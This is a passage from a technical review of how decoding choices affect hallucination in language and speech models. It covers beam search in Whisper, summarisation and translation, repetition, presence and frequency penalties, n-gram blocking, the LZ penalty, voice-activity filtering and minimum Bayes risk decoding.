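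In ordinary speech, beam search usually lowers the WER, as it did on average in the original Whisper tests and in those of de Zuazo and colleagues. It could still do considerable harm on difficult audio without affecting these averages, because the usual test recordings contain very little such audio. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* searched several collections for clips whose transcripts had long runs of a repeated token, or words where a voice detector found no speech. It found these failures in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and videos had been cut down to the speech.

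Large gains on a speech benchmark can also come from several settings changed together. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) used Whisper small on recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the speech muscles. With greedy decoding and a limit of 200 tokens, the character error rate was 103.6%, although the recordings averaged only 2.4 seconds. A beam width of five, a ban on repeated three-token sequences and a length limit tied to the recording's duration together cut the rate by 26 percentage points. Versions of the model adapted to dysarthric speech improved by less than five points because they had few repetition loops to remove. The test can't separate the effect of the beam from those of the ban and the length limit, either of which would shorten a loop alone.

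### Summaries, where the source is complete

The best evidence for beam search comes from summarisation. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared greedy decoding, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ and beam search with a width of ten. They ran BART-large (406 million parameters) on two sets of news articles: CNN/DM, whose summaries have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, whose single-sentence summaries are much freer. For 200 articles from each set, three annotators checked each summary sentence they were shown against the article, and the majority judgement was final.

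| Method | CNN/DM, no factual error | XSum, no factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 81.5% | 32.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Beam search | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Beam search, then ranking by faithfulness | 98.5% | 49.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 98.5% | 56.5% |

Sampling was clearly the worst method on both datasets. On CNN/DM, beam search beat greedy decoding and reduced the share of summaries with major errors from 4% to zero. On XSum, it did worse than greedy decoding by three summaries out of 200, a difference too small to be meaningful. The common summary of this study, that beam search is the most faithful method, is therefore well supported against sampling, but against greedy decoding it is supported only on CNN/DM.

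Automatic measures were more favourable. The DAE error rate on CNN/DM fell from 8.2% with greedy decoding to 5.8% at beam width two, 4.1% at width four and 3.3% at width ten, so most of the benefit came from the first few beams. On XSum it fell only from 65.4% to 63.5%, and the score on another automatic measure, FactCC, got slightly worse.

The training data may explain the difference. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work that found unsupported content in more than 70% of reference summaries. A model that learns from such examples gives unsupported statements a high probability, and a better search for probable text will find them.

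Often the beam already contained a more faithful summary, but the model's own score did not put it first. Wan and colleagues therefore tried two ways to use the article in the choice. The first took the finished candidates and ranked them with a combination of automatic faithfulness measures. The second, lookahead, changed the score of each possible next token:

$$f(y_t) = \ln P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + w \cdot \max_{y' \in L} h(y', x)$$

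Here $x$ is the article, $L$ is a set of complete summaries that begin with the tokens chosen so far, $h$ measures how well each summary agrees with the article, and $w$ is a weight. In the paper's example, "World" is the most probable next word but leads to a false summary, and lookahead makes the system choose "British" instead. On XSum, lookahead raised the share of summaries without errors by 13 percentage points over plain beam search. By the annotators' count, widening the beam from one to ten had brought no improvement on that dataset. Lookahead was slower, taking about 3 seconds per summary compared with 0.4 for greedy decoding.

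Newer work adds little direct confirmation that beam search is more factual. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) repeats the conclusion, but cites Wan and colleagues and one other paper for it. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) had language models restate key facts to detect hallucinations, and a beam width of five beat greedy decoding in most settings. Because this tested detection, it is only indirect evidence on whether beam search makes a text more faithful. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a small model that answers questions about images hallucinated in 34% of cases whether it used beam search or greedy decoding, and the greedy answers scored slightly higher.

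### Translation, where the best-scoring output can be empty

Researchers first found the limits of beam search in machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) asked what would happen if the search were perfect. A program can't check every possible translation, but because each extra token lowers a translation's probability, it can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. This let them find their model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences.

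| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, and for sentences longer than 40 tokens this was almost always the case. Beam search worked well because it failed to find the most probable translation.

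Stahlberg and Byrne then ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source. Many of the new highest-scoring translations were only slightly longer than the limit, so the empty output was an extreme case of a general bias toward short text. Length normalisation restored normal lengths, but exact search with it scored 36.4 BLEU on the part of the test set where they could run it, compared with 37.0 for beam search of width ten without normalisation.

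*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) reports an effect that is harder to notice than an empty translation. Wang and Sennrich trained a German-to-English system on medical texts and tested it on software manuals, laws, subtitles and the Koran. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines". The second output is a stock phrase from medicine leaflets, much as "Thanks for watching" is from videos.

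Two people with good German and English judged which translations were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The table shows the results for two versions of the system. The second was trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence.

| Beam width | Hallucinations, standard | BLEU, standard | Hallucinations, label smoothing | BLEU, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
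| 1 | 28% | 8.9 | 27% | 10.6 |
| 4 | 35% | 9.7 | 33% | 11.2 |
| 50 | 37% | 9.3 | 39% | 9.4 |

Increasing the beam width from one to four improved BLEU but made hallucinations more common, so choosing between these widths by BLEU would have favored the one with more hallucinations. The samples were small (200 translations per system at widths 1 and 50), so individual hallucination rates could be off by several percentage points, but the rate also rose with each increase in width for two other systems trained with a different objective. On medical texts, only 1–2% of translations at width four were hallucinations.

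Wang and Sennrich traced the cause by measuring the probability the model gave to each token in correct translations and in random medical sentences. On unfamiliar texts, the correct translation had a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the unrelated sentences were about as probable. A narrow search usually discards the unrelated sentence at the start, but a wide search is more likely to keep it past those first tokens, when its probability is no longer clearly lower at each step.

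These systems are small and old. Larger models still have the underlying problem, though fine-tuning them to follow instructions reduces it. Yoshida and colleagues ran the exact search on three seven-billion-parameter models with 1,000 prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base model, LLaMA, and for 16% and 7.7% with its instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco. Some of the other most probable responses were also degenerate, such as repetitions of the prompt.

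Ordinary beam widths seem to do little damage to the overall quality of translation by large models. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for German-to-English translation scored 41.6 BLEU with a beam width of five and 39.2 when sampling at temperature 0.1. The scores were closer on COMET, which better reflects meaning, at 83.9 and 83.5. Sampling was more accurate on words absent from the fine-tuning data (56% versus 49%), while beam search was better on frequent words. The paper does not report hallucinations by beam width. In another study of translation by language models, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), 60% to 80% of hallucinations were repetitive, so the fluent but unrelated sentences of 2020 may no longer be the main failure.

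Wider beams still make one kind of unfaithful output, text in the wrong language, more common. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) observed this in a multilingual translation system, along with a marked fall in BLEU. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested Command R, a general language model, on requests to answer in a language other than the prompt's. For non-Indo-European languages, its score for using the right language fell from 73.9 with greedy decoding to 65.6 with a beam width of ten. At its best width, beam search still scored higher than nucleus sampling on this measure.

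### When a wider search helps

Search is most useful when the source allows few acceptable outputs and the model ranks them sensibly. LLaMA's most probable response was non-empty mostly for prompts that asked for a fact with a single answer. Transcribing clear speech in a familiar language is similar, as is writing a summary that stays close to the article. In these cases, a poor first token is often an accident that a second or third beam can correct.

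The risk grows as the source gives less guidance, whether because the recording is mostly noise, the text comes from an unfamiliar field, or the task allows many good answers. The model then spreads probability over many alternatives, and a single fixed phrase can be more probable than any one of them. Wang and Sennrich's results suggest that the same model, with a width of four, can be safe on one kind of text and hallucinate in a third of cases on another. A width tuned on clean test data may therefore be wrong for the inputs where users most need protection.

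The gain in probability from a wider search is also a poor guide to the gain in quality. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) compared search widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on translation from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a model built for translation. Only about half of the languages benefited from a width of 7. In a smaller set of languages, features such as word order and the amount of training data explained about half of the variation in how much more probable the translations became, but less than a tenth of the variation in how much their quality improved. The quality score compares characters with a reference translation, so it can't show whether any remaining errors were made-up content.

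Testing Whisper on recordings like those it will transcribe, including their pauses and background noise, is a sensible way to choose the beam width. Greedy decoding is safer for long stretches without speech, at least by the counts of Barański and colleagues, and a width of five is probably better for continuous clear speech. Whisper applies the same width to every window, even when a recording contains both. Another way to use several candidates is to choose the one that agrees best with the others instead of the most probable one, but a stock phrase can still be chosen if it appears often enough among them.

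## Penalising or forbidding repeated tokens

Unlike raising the temperature or widening the beam, penalising repeated tokens changes the model's ranking of the next tokens. The penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so the second-ranked token can overtake the first. This can stop a loop, because a loop consists entirely of tokens that have already appeared, but it can also suppress a name or number that the text needs to repeat.

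### The formulas

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the *repetition penalty* in *CTRL* to avoid both loops and the errors that sampling causes. They kept greedy decoding but divided each previously generated token's logit by a number $\theta$. They recommended setting $\theta$ to about 1.2, and added that the method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

Division has the wrong effect on negative logits. A logit of −6 becomes −5, so the penalty makes the token more probable. Current libraries multiply negative logits by $\theta$ instead. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, give the corrected rule, which in the notation used so far is

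$$u_i' = \begin{cases} u_i/\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has appeared and } u_i > 0 \\ u_i \times \theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has appeared and } u_i \le 0 \\ u_i & \text{if token } i \text{ has not appeared} \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 changes nothing, and a value below 1 rewards repetition.

The *presence penalty* and the *frequency penalty* subtract from the logit:

$$u_i' = u_i - \alpha_{\text{pres}} \times [c_i > 0] - \alpha_{\text{freq}} \times c_i$$

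Here $c_i$ is the number of times token $i$ has appeared in the output, and the square bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty is the same after one appearance as after fifty, while the frequency penalty grows with each appearance.

*N-gram blocking* is stricter and prevents any sequence of $n$ tokens from occurring twice. Before each step, the program finds every earlier occurrence of the last $n-1$ tokens and sets the logit of each token that followed them to minus infinity.

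Suppose a model is about to write a year. The correct year, which has already appeared in the text, has a logit of 6.0, while a wrong year that has not appeared has a logit of 5.5.

| Setting | Correct year | Wrong year | Greedy decoding writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.0 | 5.5 | The correct year |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | The wrong year |
| Presence penalty 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | The correct year |
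| Presence penalty 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | The wrong year |
| Frequency penalty 0.2, after one mention | 5.8 | 5.5 | The correct year |
| Frequency penalty 0.2, after three mentions | 5.4 | 5.5 | The wrong year |

Any repetition penalty above 1.09 produces the wrong year. The sentence stays fluent, and the first mention of the year is still correct, so a careful reader might notice the contradiction unless they see only the second mention. A more confident model would get the year right, because a logit of 7.0 for the correct year would fall only to 5.8.

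The effect of the repetition penalty also depends on the size of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax formula cancels it, but it does change the penalty's effect. If both years had logits 10 higher, the penalty would lower the correct one from 16.0 to 13.3, far below the wrong one at 15.5. If both were 5 lower, the correct year would fall from 1.0 to 0.83 and still beat the wrong one at 0.5. The same setting of 1.2 can therefore be harmless in one model and harmful in another that gives the same probabilities. Presence and frequency penalties don't have this problem, since they subtract a fixed amount.

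Zhu and colleagues tested greedy decoding on GPT-2 XL with a penalty of 1.5 on tokens from the last 100 positions. In 44% of cases, it chose a token other than the one the model ranked most probable before the penalty, compared with 46% for nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$. Penalised greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but this result makes it doubtful that Keskar and colleagues' method relies on the model's predictions more than sampling does, as they suggested, when the penalty is strong.

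Zhu and colleagues suggest that their method reduces hallucinations, and they show an example in which it gave more accurate information about the company DeepMind than the alternatives. They acknowledge that they ran no experiments on factual accuracy. They also found that strong penalties make texts too short, because the penalty does not apply to the end-of-text marker, which has not appeared yet. In a transcript or summary, that would mean missing content, which is easier to overlook than a loop.

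### Text that has to repeat

Faithful output often contains the same tokens many times. A contract names the same two parties throughout, and a financial report repeats the same year in its headings. Tables repeat tags, programs repeat variable names and brackets, and songs repeat refrains. Based on the formulas, we should expect errors in all of these cases, though the kind of error differs.

A changed variable name will often stop a program from running, and a missing bracket almost always will. A missing tag leaves a table visibly malformed. Somebody will probably notice these failures, but a changed figure inside a table cell is easier to miss because the table still looks normal.

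Many models write numbers one digit at a time, so penalising repeated tokens can change a number. Suppose a text contains the year 1987 and no 6. When the model writes the year again, a repetition penalty lowers the logit of 7 but not of 6, and 1987 may become 1986. Once all ten digits have appeared, the penalty applies to all of them. A penalty of 1.2 then reduces logits of 6.0 and 5.5 to 5.0 and 4.58, so the correct digit again has the higher logit. A frequency penalty continues to distort the choice, because it always favours the digits that the text has used least.

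N-gram blocking allows short repetitions but makes longer ones impossible. Suppose a program bans repeated three-token sequences, a common setting in summarisation, and each word is one token. A summary begins "The Bank of England raised rates", and a later sentence reaches "the Bank of". The program now bans "England", because "Bank of England" has already appeared, so the model has to finish the name with something else, such as "Scotland". The ban takes effect only at the last token of the sequence, when the model has already written the start of the name and other endings are likely. A penalty strong enough to prevent the whole name would probably have done less damage here, since the model could then have written "the central bank".

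A ban on repeating any three-token sequence can also prevent a correct transcript of speech. If every word and comma is one token, the model can't transcribe "no, no, no" in the middle of a sentence, because the third "no" would complete a second copy of "no, no".

A ban on longer sequences causes fewer such errors but stops loops later. With $n = 20$, a single repeated token would appear 20 times in a row before the ban blocked it.

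These examples follow from the rules and do not show how often such errors occur. The frequency depends on how close the alternatives' scores are to the correct token's, and a good model usually scores the correct name or digit well above the alternatives.

### When the source counts as a repetition

The original penalty covered only tokens that the model had generated. Some widely used software also applies it to tokens in the prompt. For chatbots and similar models, the prompt contains the article to summarise or the text to correct, so the penalty lowers the score of every word in the source before the model has written anything.

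According to vLLM's *sampling_params* documentation, the repetition penalty covers both the prompt and the output, while the presence and frequency penalties cover only the output. Modular, which makes similar software, also bases its frequency penalty on the generated text. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes the prompt by default, but a change by alex-jw-brooks (2025) has let programmers exclude it since April 2025.

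| Setting | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Original repetition penalty (Keskar and colleagues) | No effect | Lowered |
| Repetition penalty in vLLM | Lowered | Lowered |
| Presence and frequency penalties in vLLM | No effect | Lowered |
| Repetition penalty in Transformers, by default | Lowered | Lowered |

In the example with the two years, the correct year now only has to appear in the source for the penalty to apply. Its score drops to 5.0 before the model has written it even once, while the wrong year, which the source doesn't contain, stays at 5.5. The setting therefore favours invented content over supported content in general.

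The problem is smaller for models such as BART, which process the source in a separate encoder, because the penalty covers only the decoder's tokens. Whisper also has a separate encoder, but some software gives the decoder the text from the previous window. The penalty could then make Whisper less likely to output a name that the speaker mentioned half a minute earlier.

Staruch and Graliński measured the effect of applying the penalty to the source in grammatical error correction, where most of the output should be an exact copy of the input. They tested three language models (Qwen3-4B, Gemma2-9B and EuroLLM-22B) on English, German and Ukrainian, with greedy decoding and penalties from 0.90 to 1.10. They ran each model in three versions: with only a detailed prompt, with only training for the task, and with both.

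Precision in this test is the share of the model's changes that match a correction by a human expert, and recall is the share of the experts' corrections that the model made. The table gives English results for the trained Gemma model without the detailed prompt and for the EuroLLM model without special training.

| Penalty | Gemma, precision | Gemma, recall | EuroLLM, precision | EuroLLM, recall |
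|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77.3% | 66.6% | 57.7% | 64.3% |
| 1.00 (none) | 74.6% | 72.8% | 51.5% | 67.1% |
| 1.05 | 67.2% | 74.9% | 38.5% | 66.9% |
| 1.10 | 54.9% | 74.5% | 23.3% | 63.4% |

Without a penalty, EuroLLM made about one wrong change for every right one. With a penalty of 1.10, it made more than three wrong changes for every right one and found fewer of the real errors. Keskar and colleagues recommended 1.2, which is well outside the range that Staruch and Graliński tested. Staruch and Graliński's first trials suggested that any penalty above 1.10 would do still more harm.

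Some changes counted as wrong don't alter the meaning. At 1.10, for example, one model needlessly changed "the criminal life to the life of the hard working person" into "the criminal lifestyle with that of the hardworking person". The figures therefore measure how often the model departs from the source's wording, not how often it invents facts.

The study also didn't test the penalty on the output alone, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from penalising prompt tokens and how much from penalising output tokens. Most of it probably came from the prompt, because a corrected sentence repeats few words other than common ones like "the", so a penalty on the output alone would have little to act on. The detailed instructions made hardly any difference to the trained models, which suggests that the prompt tokens that mattered were those of the sentence to be corrected.

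Some models were much more sensitive to the penalty than others. At a penalty of 1.10, Qwen3-4B without special training lost only about four percentage points of precision (from 50.9% to 46.5%), while EuroLLM lost 28. Staruch and Graliński suspect that training for the task changes the size of the logits and so amplifies the penalty, which fits the arithmetic above. A setting that works for one model is therefore not a safe default for another.

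In all 27 combinations of model, version and language in the main comparison, the best penalty setting was below 1, which rewards repeating the source. The score weights precision more heavily than recall, which favours cautious settings, but precision is also closer to what faithfulness requires.

### Rewarding words from the source

The Transformers library has a separate setting for this purpose, the *encoder repetition penalty*. Despite its name, a value above 1 makes tokens from the source more likely. The code in Hugging Face's *Add hallucination filter* takes the reciprocal of the user's number and applies the usual rule. With a setting of 1.2, a logit of 6.0 becomes 7.2 and a logit of −6.0 becomes −5.0. In the example with the years, a correct year from the source would score 1.7 higher than the wrong one, instead of 0.5 higher.

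Hugging Face's documentation, *Utilities for Generation*, recommends the setting for avoiding hallucination in tasks such as summarisation, but its own example shows how this can fail. Given the prompt "Alice and Bob. The third member's name was", a small language model correctly continues "not mentioned." With the setting at 1.2, the model writes that the third member's name was Bob, then repeats the sentence.

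The setting turned a faithful answer into a false one because it rewards words from the source, and "Bob" appears there while "not mentioned" doesn't. This reward helps when the answer can be copied from the source. If the source doesn't contain the answer, the most faithful response is often to say so, usually in words that aren't in the source. The example also ends in a repetition, which the ordinary penalty is supposed to prevent.

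Using both settings at once doesn't solve this. If a chatbot-style model runs with both at 1.2, the reward and the penalty cancel exactly for every token in the prompt, leaving a penalty only on words the model introduced itself. That might be a reasonable compromise for faithfulness, but it does nothing to stop a loop made of words from the source.

Transformers also has a setting that forbids the output from repeating n-grams in the prompt. Hugging Face intends it to make chatbots more talkative. In its example, Alice says she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves. Normally Bob repeats her answer word for word, but with the ban he replies "My cats are very cute." This improves small talk, but in a summary or transcript the ban would force the model to rephrase every name, quotation and figure from the prompt that is at least n tokens long.

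### Penalties in reasoning models

Developers are most tempted to use penalties for long reasoning, because reasoning models loop readily at low temperatures. The model cards for Qwen's open models suggest a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce endless repetition, and warn that a high value can lead to language mixing and slightly worse performance. This is developer advice, not a measurement, but the penalty formula may explain the mixing. After a few thousand tokens of English reasoning, the penalty applies to nearly all the common English words. Their Chinese equivalents, which the model can also use fluently, have not appeared and keep their full logits. A presence penalty of 2 divides the odds of a used word relative to an unused one by about seven.

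In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested the standard penalties on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models answered competition mathematics problems (AIME) and difficult science questions (GPQA), with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. The researchers tried repetition penalties from 1.1 to 1.5 and frequency penalties from 0.1 to 1.0, at temperatures from 0 to 1.

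To detect loops, they searched for strings that occurred at least 20 times and also had GPT-4o judge whether the text looked like a malfunction. They added the second check because ordinary mathematical working is full of repeated expressions.

The frequency penalty failed badly, even at low values. Reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, and the penalty on a token grows with each use. At a penalty of 0.3, a comma that has appeared 100 times has its logit lowered by 30, enough to rule it out. Once the model can no longer use commas, spaces or the word "the", the text becomes incoherent. In one excerpt from QwQ-32B, each time the penalty ended one loop, it pushed the model into repeating another token.

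The repetition penalty did better but still left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures, depending on the model and task. Ginart and colleagues attribute this to the penalty staying the same however often a token has appeared. The model becomes more likely to continue a loop with each copy, as the earlier experiments on self-reinforcement showed, so a loop that gets past its first few copies will probably continue. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because it again makes essential tokens such as spaces and full stops too improbable.

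Their own method, the *LZ penalty*, borrows from the same family of compression algorithms as Whisper's repetition check. At each step, it estimates how many bits every possible next token would add to a compressed version of the recent text. Tokens that would compress well gain little, and tokens that would compress badly gain a lot:

$$u_i' = u_i + \alpha \times b_i$$

| Next token | Value of $b_i$ | Change to the logit at $\alpha = 0.15$ |
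|---|---|---|
| Doesn't occur in the recent text | $\log_2$ of the vocabulary size, about 17 | +2.55 |
| Last occurred 100 tokens back | $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ | +1.00 |
| Last occurred 10 tokens back | $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ | +0.50 |
| Would extend a phrase that is already repeating | Between −1 and 0 | −0.15 to 0 |

The method uses only the most recent 512 tokens. With these settings, Ginart and colleagues found practically no loops at any temperature, including 0, and no loss of accuracy on either set of questions. The extra computation slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%.

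The method can still cause factual errors, despite this strong result for reasoning models. Suppose the correct year last appeared 100 tokens back. Its logit rises from 6.0 to 7.0, while the logit of the wrong year, which hasn't appeared, rises from 5.5 to 8.05. The wrong year now leads by more than it did under the repetition penalty. Any token in the window loses at least 1.2 relative to a token outside it. Accuracy probably held up in the tests because the right token had a much larger lead than in this example. A correct token that is 15 times as probable as its closest unused rival will stay ahead even with the largest gap in the table.

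The tests also measured only whether the final answer was right. Neither set of questions comes with a source document, so the results can't show whether the penalty makes a summary or a transcript less faithful.

The loop counts may also be too favourable. The penalty discourages the same exact repetition that the detector searches for, so a model that kept restating an idea in different words would avoid the penalty and go undetected. When Pipis and colleagues raised the temperature, loops often gave way to other unproductive text. The same could happen here, though the unchanged accuracy suggests that few correct answers were lost this way.

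The LZ penalty can shift the log-odds between two tokens by at most 2.7. That is too little to overcome the log-odds that Chen and Wang measured after 200 copies, so the penalty could not end a loop that had gone on for that long. It must stop loops before they become established, so it has to be on from the start and will affect every passage, including the great majority that would never have looped.

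Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse when a user asks for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times. They also note that recent chat models hardly need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding.

### Descriptions of tables

The evidence so far concerns models that worked reasonably well before the penalty, but the models in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation* (Haussmann, 2025) hardly worked without one. Haussmann trained versions of mT5, a multilingual model, to describe tables of statistics in English, Arabic, French, Portuguese and several African languages. The outputs were highly repetitive, especially outside English. One Swahili description kept repeating "cha juu", meaning "high".

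Some of the models first wrote a *blueprint*, a short list of questions and answers about the table, and then wrote a description based on the blueprint. A model could get stuck repeating itself in the blueprint and never reach the description, so Haussmann added a repetition penalty during generation.

On a small English model, all the automatic scores improved as the penalty rose to 1.4, then declined. But Haussmann chose 1.2 because it already stopped most of the serious loops and changed normal text less. Here a penalty was clearly better than none. An output with half a blueprint and a loop contains no description, so almost anything that lets the model finish will score higher.

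The main measure of *attributability*, Haussmann's term for faithfulness to the table, was a model trained on human judgements. Its scores correlated with those judgements at 0.59, far better than ordinary measures of overlap with a reference text did.

| Model (all with a penalty of 1.2) | Without blueprints | With blueprints |
|---|---|---|
| English only, small | 0.513 | 0.523 |
| All languages, small | 0.552 | 0.542 |
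| All languages, large | 0.552 | 0.544 |

The blueprints in the last two rows are in the language of the description. They helped slightly in English but slightly hurt the multilingual models. Haussmann attributes this to translation errors in the training data and to the models' failure to use their own blueprints. In one case, the blueprint correctly picked out 88% and the year 2003, but the description mentioned only the year.

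The penalty may have contributed to that failure, a possibility that Haussmann doesn't discuss. The blueprint is part of the output, so every name and number in it has appeared before the model starts the description. The penalty then lowers the probability of the tokens that the description should take from the blueprint. Haussmann's proposed remedy, a decoding method that favours words from the blueprint, would have the opposite effect. A simple test would be to reset the penalty when the description begins.

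Descriptions generated with the penalty on still contained plenty of unfaithful text. Some had phrases such as "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent", and one about women in Tanzania described them as being in the United States. The first example shows that a penalty of 1.2 doesn't prevent all repetition of numbers. A stronger penalty might have changed the second "15" to something else, which would have made the sentence more sensible but not necessarily true.

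### Reading documents

Programs that read page images need to repeat text more than almost any others, since tables and forms are repetitive by design, but they are also prone to loops. Nougat, an early program for reading scientific papers, looped on 1.5% of its test pages and more often on unfamiliar kinds of documents. *Nougat* (2023) describes two types of loop that are hard to catch. In one, the model alternates between two sentences and changes a few words each time. In the other, which sometimes occurs in lists of references, it numbers the repetitions.

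N-gram blocking would miss many of these, because no long sequence occurs twice if a word or number changes every few tokens. Banning shorter n-grams would catch more of them, but would also break up the page's real repetitions. The rule can't distinguish a numbered list from a model that is counting upwards.

The published code for DeepSeek-OCR, a document reader from the Chinese company DeepSeek, blocks repeated n-grams but exempts the tags for table cells. Without the exemption, a ban on repeated four-token sequences would make a table with three rows impossible, since the same four tags (end of cell, end of row, start of row, start of cell) separate each row from the next. The ban still applies to the cells' contents, so if a long run of cells contains the same values twice, the model must write something that isn't on the page.

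*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a detector that uses repetition to filter pages after the text is complete. It combines compressibility, repeated lines and table rows, and repeated word sequences with the page's dominant content type. The content type is needed because a legitimate table and a loop can have similar statistics. A detector of this kind can use the whole page, and a mistake results in a missing page, whereas a ban during generation is applied at each token and a mistake introduces an error into the text.

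There is little evidence on what document readers write when a ban stops a loop. *Semantic Triplet Restoration* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-OCR often failed on images of long Chinese tables, sometimes by repeating a few characters up to the length limit and sometimes by inventing the table's structure. These runs sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so randomness alone did not prevent the loops. Since the same model produces both failures on the same kind of page, a ban could plausibly replace repeated characters with invented structure.

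*DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) reports that in production the newer model repeated itself on 4.17% of users' images, down from 6.25% for its predecessor, and on 2.88% of PDF files, down from 3.69%. The developers relied on the repetition rate because they had no correct transcripts of the production data. The rate is a reasonable way to compare the two models, but it would be almost worthless as a measure of n-gram blocking, because a strict enough ban can bring it close to zero even on pages that the model cannot read at all.

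## Alternatives that check the source or return nothing

Most of the heuristics so far do not independently check the output against its source. Whisper's no-speech probability depends on the audio, but it comes from the same decoder that produces the invented text. An independent check needs evidence from a separate system, such as a speech detector or a model that compares a translation with the original sentence.

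### Filtering the audio and the transcript

A *voice activity detector* marks the parts of a recording that contain speech. If Whisper receives only those parts, it has less silence and noise to fill with text. Barański and colleagues compared two such detectors with other remedies, again by adding non-speech sounds to short recordings of speech. They had not used these sounds to build their list of common invented phrases.

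| Remedy | WER, noise before or after the speech | WER, noise also under the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Skipping silences longer than 20 seconds | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero voice detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Silero, then removing loops and listed phrases | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Without any remedy, only 21.3% of the files contained a detected loop or listed phrase, so long loops in those files must account for most of the WER of 104.8%. Skipping silences cut the WER by more than half but lowered the share of affected files only to 14.6%, probably because it mainly prevented the longest loops. With Silero, the share fell to 0.2%.

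Barański and colleagues clean a finished transcript by deleting the repeats in any loop, then searching for phrases on their list, which excludes everyday English such as "thank you". Users can change the list to suit their recordings. A hospital, for example, could safely delete every "subtitles by", since doctors are unlikely to say it.

Barański and colleagues also used *forced alignment*, which does compare the text with the audio. A second speech model, wav2vec 2.0, works out when each sound in a suspected phrase would have to occur and how well the recording supports it. If Whisper writes "thanks for watching" over the hum of a fridge, the sounds should get low probabilities or implausible lengths. This check helps to keep a listed phrase that somebody really said, but it requires extra computing. They applied it only to suspected phrases, so an invented sentence that wasn't on the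 list would go undetected.

The test provides little evidence about the risk of deleting real speech, because its recordings were sentences that people had read aloud for a public dataset. Such speech is easy for a voice detector to recognize and unlikely to contain "thanks for watching". Someone who speaks softly or has a speech impairment could lose whole sentences.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* gives a better idea of the risk from phrase lists. Its list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages matched 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on real recordings without speech. But on recordings from the same collection that contained speech, it also exactly matched roughly a fifth of outputs, some of which were presumably correct. A long list is therefore much safer to use after a voice detector has found no speech.

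A short list of phrases to remove may miss most invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that phrase removal lowered the average share of non-speech clips with invented text only from 47% to 44%. That list came from 1,200 clips, so the much larger public list from Barański and colleagues might catch more.

Voice detection also can't prevent inventions in the middle of speech, such as those in the HALAS recordings of earnings calls.

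### Choosing the transcript that agrees with the others

*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* draws several outputs from the model and returns the one that agrees best with the rest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in H} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in H} u(y, y')$$

Here $H$ is the set of $N$ sampled outputs, and the *utility* $u$ measures how similar two of them are. Suppose somebody says "We close on Friday" and the recogniser draws four samples. For simplicity, let $u$ be the share of words that match in the same position.

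| Sample | Agreement with A, B, C and D | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: "We close on Friday" | 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.63 |
| B: "We closed on Friday" | 0.75, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.56 |
| C: "We close on Fridays" | 0.75, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.56 |
| D: "Thank you" | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

The three guesses at the real sentence differ slightly but support one another, so the method returns A even if "Thank you" is the single most probable text and beam search would have chosen it.

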